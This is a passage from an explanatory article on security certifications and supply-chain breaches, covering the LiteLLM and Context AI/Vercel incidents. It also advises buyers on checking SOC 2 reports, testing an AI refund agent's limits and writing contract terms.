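On 24 March 2026, days after the allegations against Delve appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The versions were available for about 40 minutes and searched victims' computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the attack did not affect customers of its cloud service or users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software.

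Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM had not restricted its release system to a specific version of Trivy. The scanner also ran in the same environment as everything else, where it could read the long-lived keys for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

A sound audit of the release system might have flagged those keys, since both standards cover access to credentials. The auditor probably would not have predicted that the scanner would become malicious, and neither standard requires a company to lock every tool it uses to a specific version. LiteLLM offered the reports to enterprise customers on request, so outsiders could not tell from the advertised certificates whether the audits covered the release system.

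LiteLLM then changed providers. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would seek both certifications again with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* followed on 8 September. Attackers published another malicious version 43 days later.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes how they did it:

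- On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published an administrator's key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Someone deleted the file about three hours later and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.
- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to take over the platform. It held a token with the full powers of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code.
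- The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens and to override the rule that a colleague must approve changes to the release system.
- On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Releases had normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week so that any two engineers could release a version. No report from September could have covered that change. The change may not have been decisive, since the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule, as Wang points out.

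The unrevoked key is a better test of what an audit could have done. An auditor who heard about the exposed key that summer and asked for proof of its revocation would have found the problem before the attacker did. But the September report may have covered a period that ended before 27 May, or may have excluded the experimental platform, so it could be accurate and still have missed the key.

The timing of the attacks does not justify blaming the March attack on Delve's paperwork or, by the same reasoning, the October attack on Vanta and the new auditor. In both attacks, LiteLLM kept powerful credentials where a compromised program could reach them, which a company can do regardless of how good its auditor is. By late November, LiteLLM (2026) had brought in the security firm Trail of Bits to help harden the software, which addresses the weakness more directly than another certificate would.

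### Context AI and Vercel

Context AI offered a consumer product, AI Office Suite, that could connect to a user's Google account. The newsletter writer Sora reports that TechCrunch confirmed Delve had handled Context AI's security certifications, and adds that Context AI has since taken this work elsewhere.

The attack began in February 2026, when a Context AI employee downloaded a malicious game exploit that stole login details from their computer. RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*, which relies on a statement by the web-hosting company Vercel, says the attacker then obtained a Vercel employee's access token. The Vercel employee had signed up for AI Office Suite with a work account and granted it every permission it requested. Context AI says in its *Security Update* that the attacker appears to have used such a token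 to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, and that Vercel was never its customer.

An audit of Context AI could have checked how it protected staff computers and how it stored users' tokens. Good controls on either might have stopped the attack, if the certificate covered the consumer product. Public accounts of Delve's role don't make clear whether the certificate did.

No certificate would have helped Vercel, though, because Vercel had no reason to read one. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* observes that the company did not consider Context AI a supplier. Vercel's own settings let an employee give an outside application broad access to company data. Blocking that access would have limited the damage whether or not Context AI's certificate was reliable.

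### How to read the report

A SOC 2 report usually begins with the auditor's opinion and a short statement signed by management. The next sections contain the company's description of its system and the list of controls, with the auditor's tests and results. The report may also include other information that the auditor hasn't examined. The tests and results are the most useful part, but many readers stop after the opinion.

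**A buyer should check who signed the report.** American state boards of accountancy publish registers of licensed firms, and the AICPA has a public search for peer review results. The licence number in the report must belong to the firm on the cover. DeepDelver found a leaked draft with one firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion. The buyer should also ask the firm whether it issued the report, using contact details from the register, not the report. For an ISO/IEC certificate, the buyer should check with the accreditation body. A valid licence and a clean peer review rule out an impostor, but the firm may still have done a careless audit.

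The buyer should check that the report names the same agent, tools and connected systems the buyer will rely on, and that the tests cover them. In one leaked report, the description listed all five SOC 2 categories as in scope, but DeepDelver found tests only for security.

**The tests and the exceptions are worth reading.** An exception is a case in which a control did not work as described. A report with two exceptions and a sensible explanation of each is often more reassuring than a report with none, because the auditor evidently looked for problems. The verbs show how she tested each control. If she only "inquired" about the refund limit, she asked an employee. If she "inspected" it, she looked at a document or a setting, and if she "reperformed" it, she tried it herself.

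The buyer should also mark every control that the auditor could not test. There may be a good reason it wasn't tested, since a company without incidents can't show how it handled one. But the buyer shouldn't count an untested control as successful, even if the auditor's opinion on the whole report is clean.

A buyer can check a report for generic text by replacing the supplier's name with a competitor's. If the description still sounds right, it contains little information about the supplier. Buyers with many suppliers can do better by running the reports through a program that compares text. Reading them side by side is less reliable, because a larger logo or a longer company description pushes the same sentences onto different pages.

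Template language alone doesn't show that an audit was fake. DeepDelver found the usual Delve sentences in the system description for Lovable, but a different audit firm had written tests and conclusions specific to Lovable. Identical test results across reports are far more worrying than identical descriptions.

A buyer should check the certificate's dates and what has changed since the audit. The auditor should have signed long enough after the audit period ended to have examined the last months' records. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes the allegation that Delve's reports had conclusions before the period was over. For the months since the audit period, suppliers often send a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed. This is only the supplier's own statement, so the buyer should also ask for a dated list of changes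 to the model, tools, limits and approval rules.

**It helps to ask for the latest attack-test report.** A website's claim that a penetration test took place isn't enough, since DeepDelver's employer made that claim without having had a test. The full report should say who the testers were, which version they attacked, how many distinct attacks they tried and how many succeeded.

The buyer should set up a test copy with the settings and permissions the agent will actually have, then attempt the few actions that would do the buyer the most harm. For a refund agent, the obvious test is to request a payment just above the limit, first through the agent and then directly with the agent's key.

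### A report that passes on paper

Suppose the payment company receives a SOC 2 Type 2 report on the retailer's refund agent, with a favourable opinion and no exceptions.

| Check | What the payment company finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The firm has a licence, passed its last peer review and confirms that it issued the report | Pass |
| Scope | The agent, its two tools and the payment system match the live deployment | Pass |
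| Tests and exceptions | The auditor did not test employee approval of refunds above $200, because the retailer reported no such refunds | Fail |
| Generic text | The description names the retailer's own systems and staff roles | Pass |
| Dates and changes | The period ended on 30 September, the auditor signed on 6 November, and the change log shows nothing important since | Pass |
| Attack tests | In October, outside testers tried 60 distinct attacks through customer messages, and none succeeded | Pass |
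| The buyer's own test | The agent refuses a $201 refund, but the payment system accepts one requested with the agent's key | Fail |

A hurried reader would probably have approved this report. The payment company can see the problem with employee approvals because it processed the retailer's refunds. Its records show 312 refunds above $200 during the period, so the auditor must have worked from an incomplete list. The employee may issue large refunds through an older system that the retailer forgot to mention, so the omission is not necessarily fraud.

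The problem with the key is different, because everything in the report about the refund limit is true. When the auditor asked the agent for a $201 refund, the agent's software refused. But only that software enforces the limit, and neither the auditor nor the testers tried the key.

The payment company doesn't have to reject the retailer. Moving the limit into the payment system may take an hour, and repeating the $201 request will show whether it worked. Accounting for the missing refunds will take longer. The auditor should explain where the list came from, test a sample of the 312 approvals and issue a corrected report if necessary. Until then, the payment company should treat large refunds as unaudited.

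### What to put in the contract

When there is little evidence, a buyer can ask for promises that are easy to check and costly to break. The terms below suit the refund agent, though the numbers are only examples.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Limits | The payment system rejects any refund above $200 that the agent requests and stops the agent's refunds at $3,000 a day |
| Changes | The retailer gives ten working days' notice of a new model, a new tool or a higher limit |
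| Exposed keys | The retailer revokes an exposed key within an hour and sends the payment company the record of revocation within a day |
| Testing | The payment company may test the agent in a test copy at any time, without notice |
| Assessors | The retailer reports within two days if an auditor resigns, withdraws a report or loses its licence |
| Losses | The retailer repays any loss caused by a breach of these terms |
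| Suspension | The payment company may block the agent immediately if it suspects a breach |

The record of revocation matters more than the one-hour deadline. LiteLLM's staff already knew in May that they had to revoke the exposed key, and a deadline might not have helped them remember. A customer waiting for proof that the key had been revoked would have noticed when none arrived.

A promise to repay losses is worth only what the retailer can afford, and the payment company may have to sue to collect, so it is better off limiting the possible loss. It could begin by letting the agent refund at most $50 at a time and $500 a day, and enforcing those caps in its own system. A thief who controlled the agent for an unwatched weekend would get $1,000 instead of $6,000. The payment company could raise the caps after three months of clean records and a convincing attack test. Low caps also give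 the retailer a reason to produce better evidence, because they leave more refunds for its staff to handle.

Small buyers will often have to accept a large vendor's standard contract. The retailer may get none of these terms from the company whose platform runs its agent, but it still controls the agent's permissions. Until the vendor provides better evidence of security than a certificate, the retailer can let the agent prepare refunds and have an employee send the money.
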